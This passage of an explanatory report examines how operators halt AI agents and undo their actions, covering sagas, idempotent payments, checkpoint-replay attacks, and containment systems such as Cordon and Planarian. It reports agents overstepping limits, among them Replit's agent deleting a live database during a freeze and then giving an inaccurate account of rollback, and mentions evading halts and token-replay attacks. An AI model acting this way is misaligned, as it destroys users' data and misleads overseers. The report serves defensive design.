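A typical error was to continue with outdated information. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh. It had entered a starting point on the map when the user asked it to start from somewhere else. In the failed attempt, it left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route, while in the successful attempt it changed the starting point and recalculated before answering. An agent that made the same error in the payment run might acknowledge a message saying it had already paid 430 suppliers, then still pay everyone the ledger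 listed as unpaid.

The success rates don't show how much harm the interruptions did, because Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the correction, but not with agents that had the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard regardless. Tasks that an agent could complete without the missing detail provide better evidence. After receiving the detail, Opus failed one of 22 such tasks and Mistral's model failed five of 14, though some of these failures could be due to chance.

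The study also suggests that weaker models do worse when interrupted late than when interrupted early. When the message came four-fifths of the way through instead of one-fifth, Opus's success rate rose from 47% to 57%, while DeepSeek's fell from 30% to 24%. But Haiku's published results are identical to DeepSeek's on every website for the last three of the four interruption points. This looks like a copying error, which weakens the evidence for the pattern. All six models are also well behind the best ones now available.

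### Whether to stop first anyway

In an emergency, it is often best for an operator to stop the agent first and deal with the consequences later. There may be no time to weigh those consequences beforehand, and the operator may not know what the agent is about to do. Resuming a halted task is also usually easier than recovering stolen money.

Stopping first is clearly right if continuing could do unlimited harm and stopping does only limited harm. If the possible harm from continuing is 10,000 times the harm from stopping, even a one in 10,000 chance of it justifies stopping. When OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers in July 2026, there was nothing to gain by letting them finish.

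The rule fails if the half-finished state is dangerous. Suppose an agent turns off a company's firewall to install an update, and someone halts it before it turns the firewall back on. The company is exposed to attack, and the risk grows the longer the firewall stays off. Letting the agent run for another minute might have been much safer. Financial tasks can have the same problem. A trading program that stops between buying and selling leaves its owner holding the shares, as happened to Knight Capital.

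An operator can prepare for this by deciding which steps an agent must not leave half done. The harness could let the payment agent finish its current payment and ledger entry before stopping. A separate program could turn the firewall back on whenever the agent stops.

Any extra time an agent gets to finish a step needs a strict limit. Otherwise the agent could avoid every halt by always being in the middle of a step. With a limit of three seconds, an agent that takes two actions a second could take at most six more. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, even six could be too many, and the company would do better to cut it off immediately and correct the ledger by hand.

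## Undoing what an agent has done

After halting an agent, its operator still has to deal with what it has already done. An agent's actions fall into roughly four classes:

| Class | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable | The agent writes a draft email or creates an empty folder | Deleting what the agent added |
| Restorable from a copy | It overwrites a spreadsheet or deletes customer records | A complete copy from before the change, and permission to write it back |
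| Open only to compensation | It pays the wrong supplier or cancels a hotel booking | A new action, such as a refund or a fresh booking, that roughly makes up for the old one |
| Irreversible | It emails medical records to a stranger or destroys the only copy of a file | Nothing can undo it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a similar scale and sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write the state back without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed version.

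People may still be able to limit the harm from an irreversible action. If an agent posts a password in public, nobody can undo the leak, but changing the password makes the leaked one useless. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats recovery as a search for a safe state, which need not be the original one. The ways to reach a safe state differ in speed, thoroughness, side effects and how well they prevent a repeat.

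### How the class can change

How easily an action can be reversed depends on the system. Deleting a file is easy to reverse if the computer moves the file to a recycle bin, but may be irreversible if it doesn't. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone closes a browser tab with unsaved text in it. Reopening the tab brought back the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered text from a richer editor.

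An agent's action can become impossible to undo as time passes. An email can be deleted while it waits in the outbox, but its effect can't be reversed once somebody has read it. If a company keeps each backup for 30 days, it can't restore data from that backup afterward.

Even a good copy becomes harder to use as people keep working. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole file from a copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Removing only the agent's change preserved that work in the four tests where the two had edited different paragraphs. Where they had changed the same line, this method left the file alone and the decision to a person. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then matched its original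 state, so comparing the two would not have revealed the lost row.

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 agent tools. They labelled 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider might see the change, so an operator should check a ready-made label against its own system before relying on it.

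### Sagas

Database engineers have long had a method for undoing long jobs. A job that runs for hours can tie up records that other users need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, each of which finishes and releases its records before the next begins. Each transaction T has a compensating transaction C that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the first three in reverse order:

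T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or the compensations make up for the part that ran. But other users can see the results of early steps, and act on them, before the job is over. Engineers later extended the method from single databases to jobs spread over many separate services, as Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* explains. Most agents also work across several services.

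The company that halted its agent after 430 confirmed payments of $2,000 and 12 uncertain ones should finish the job if the invoices are genuine. But if it learns that it had already paid them all the week before, it should reverse the new payments. If it had built the run as a saga, each payment would have three steps: set aside $2,000 in the budget, send the money, and mark the invoice as paid. The compensations would undo these steps in reverse order, by removing the mark, getting the money back from the supplier, and releasing the $2,000. The order matters because a company that released the $2,000 first might spend it and then fail to get the payment back.

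One way this plan can break down is that a compensation fails, because a supplier refuses to return the money or has gone bankrupt. Inside a single database, the system can keep retrying a compensation until it works, but software can't make a bankrupt supplier pay. If ten suppliers don't return the money, the company is $20,000 short.

A supplier may also have already acted on the payment, for example by treating it as an advance on the next order and sending a lorry of timber. A refund would not reverse that delivery.

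The company can't compensate for the 12 uncertain payments until it finds out from the bank which ones arrived. If it withdrew $2,000 from each supplier's account, it would take money from any supplier whose payment never arrived.

### Idempotent actions

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but adding $2,000 to a supplier's balance is not.

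A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key with each one and ignoring any payment whose key it has already received. If the invoices were genuine, the company could then resend all 12 uncertain payments. Compensations need the same protection, because the company may also not know whether a refund went through.

This works only if the second request carries the same key as the first, and an agent may change the key when it retries. After a crash, many harnesses can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved point earlier in its session. The model then writes its next request afresh, and it may differ slightly from the old one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob under a reference number it has made up. Bob also runs the service that confirms receipts, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The harness restores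 the agent to a point before the payment, the agent makes up a new reference number, and Bob receives another $500.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the open model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code and a simulated bank. The agent repeated the action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in every one. None guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

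A restore can also bring back a used permission. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. A dishonest employee could rewind the agent to the moment after the approval and have it delete another customer's data with the same token. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was authentic. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

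ACRFence is a proposed defence that would record every irreversible action in a log kept outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If a request meant the same thing as a logged action, the agent would receive the old reply and the action would not be repeated. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the request until someone explicitly allowed a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but had not yet built the defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since measured how five frameworks behave when they resume a saved run, and offers a fix based on a similar idea.

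For payments, the harness could more simply derive the key from the invoice number, so that the model never writes it. An invoice paid in two instalments would need two keys, but a programmer can plan for that.

### The odds of restoring everything

Suppose an operator has a 98% chance of reversing each of an agent's side effects, independently of the others. The chance of reversing all *n* effects is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 67% for 20 effects and about 2% for 200. To have a 95% chance of reversing all 200, the operator would need about a 99.97% chance of reversing each one.

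Even so, an operator with 200 effects to reverse would fail to reverse four on average, and the harm depends on what those four are. A company trying to recover 430 payments would fail to recover about nine and lose roughly $17,000, which it could probably absorb. But if the agent removed a firewall rule and the operator fails to restore it, a system that looks repaired may still be open to attack.

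Real side effects are rarely independent. If all 200 are changes to one database, and its only backup works 98% of the time, the operator has a 98% chance of restoring everything and a 2% chance of restoring nothing. Full recovery and total loss are both much more likely than they would be if the effects were independent.

### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

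Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the agent was wrong if it meant that the data was gone for good. Fortune's account doesn't make clear whether the rollback function would have worked. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes the loss as permanent, but an AI wrote that entry, and Lemkin's own account is better evidence.

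Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that he would have found "it was wrong". That goes too far if he meant that nothing was deleted, but challenging the agent's report is still good advice for recovery. An owner who believes a false report that data is lost may give up on data that a backup could restore, or start rebuilding it by hand and make a later restore harder.

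Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Antigravity

Later in 2025, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear one project's cache of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran the Windows command "rmdir /s /q d:\", which named the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder. The "/s" option deletes everything inside the named folder, and "/q" turns off the request for confirmation.

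The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) notes that deleting a folder by hand in Windows normally moves it to the Recycle Bin, but the command the agent used bypasses the bin. The agent apologised and suggested recovery software, but the user said recovery largely failed.

The agent's main mistake was using the wrong folder name, but its choice of command made the damage much worse. A harness could reduce such damage by replacing every delete command with one that moves files to a holding folder. The agent could still clear a cache, and the user would have time to notice if it had removed anything else.

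### The waitlist

In their study of 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system to find out what it could do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place.

Each person's place on a waitlist depends on everyone else's. Restoring the list would have been easy if the booking system had kept a copy and someone had noticed the change at once. Once the next person has moved up and accepted the free spot, restoring the list means taking that spot away from them. The club or restaurant could then only compensate the person who lost out, perhaps by offering them the next opening.

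The person who lost the place had no connection with the agent or its user, so they might never have found out what had happened. Wang and colleagues conclude that an action can be undone only if its designers made it keep whatever is needed to undo it. A booking system could do that by marking a removed entry as inactive and keeping its position for a day.

### Systems that hold back or reverse actions

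*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back the effects of an agent's actions until it can check the whole task. The agent edits a private copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task ends, the system examines how the steps fit together, then either releases everything or discards it. For example, it can block a chat message that summarises a log file containing a password, even though reading the log and sending a message are each allowed.

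The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks they did not think of. The recovery results are more useful. In 15 trials, Cordon undid a failed step in about four thousandths of a second, and the agent could always continue afterwards. With Git, the standard version-control tool, the agent could continue in only 12 of 15, even after a full clean-up, because Git didn't restore file permissions.

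Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it, and it doesn't cover tools whose effects it can't observe. If a crash leaves it unclear how far a command got, Cordon passes the case to a person.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent act immediately but prepares to reverse what it does. It saves the agent's files and running programs between tool calls. For changes to an outside database, it stores the old values and works out in advance how to undo each change. To go back, it undoes the database changes in reverse order, as in the saga pattern for transactions, and then restores the local files. In a replay of 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the time they took.

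So far, Planarian can reverse outside changes only in databases that use the common query language SQL. It blocks any request it has no way to compensate for, so an agent could not send an email through it. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. In a shared database, it could therefore erase a colleague's later work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

RETIRE discards model output that arrives after a change of plan. When a user changes an instruction, the harness cancels the old request to the model, but some of the old output may already be waiting in a queue. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, cancelled 18 requests on an ordinary model server and found that 170 tokens of outdated output still got through. RETIRE gives each plan a version number and discards output from old versions, which reduced the 170 to zero. It also reuses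 work that is still valid, which started the new answer 17.1% sooner. It added about 1% to the time of ordinary runs. RETIRE works only inside the model server, so it can't undo an email the agent has already sent under the old plan.

Restoring an earlier state may not help if the agent then repeats its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Going back to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

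*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, warns that weaker agents may drift further off course when they try to correct their own errors.

### The cost of holding actions back

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, found that checking an action against a set of rules took less than ten millionths of a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for people.

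In Cordon's tests, tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky action, 23% longer than the 25.6 seconds the unprotected agent took. Without the wait for approval, they would have taken about a quarter less time than the unprotected agent's, which implies that each approval took only 12 or 13 seconds. If each approval had taken two minutes, the tasks would have taken more than five times as long as the unprotected agent's. All 45 tasks were risky, so the tests don't show how much Cordon would slow down ordinary work.

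Waghmare and Sufi provide better evidence on ordinary work. They went through recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted how often their system would have asked for approval. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a pause. A company whose agents do 1,000 such tasks a day would have to handle about 1,575 approval requests daily. At two minutes each, these would take more than 52 hours, the full-time work of six or seven people.

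Sorting actions by how reversible they were would have caused 1,904 pauses, slightly more than the 1,895 caused by asking before every change. The sorting system would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. But all 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Making backups removed only one of the 1,904 pauses, because few of the actions were file changes that a backup could cover.

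Holding actions back can also stop an agent from doing its job. An agent that arranges a meeting has to send invitations and read the replies before it can book a room. If its messages wait in an outbox until the end of the task, no replies will come. The operator could split the task into parts and check each one separately, but each check would then cover less of the task.

Delaying an action's effect is often less disruptive than delaying the agent. A hosting company can hide a deleted database immediately but keep it for two days before destroying it. The agent carries on as though the database were gone, and the operator pays only for two more days of storage. A bank can schedule a payment for the next morning and let the customer cancel it overnight.

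These delays make an otherwise irreversible action easy to reverse for a while, but someone has to notice the mistake in time. A two-day delay would probably have saved PocketOS's database, because the company's service went down at once. It would do little for a company that pays money into a thief's account and finds out a month later, when the real supplier asks to be paid.
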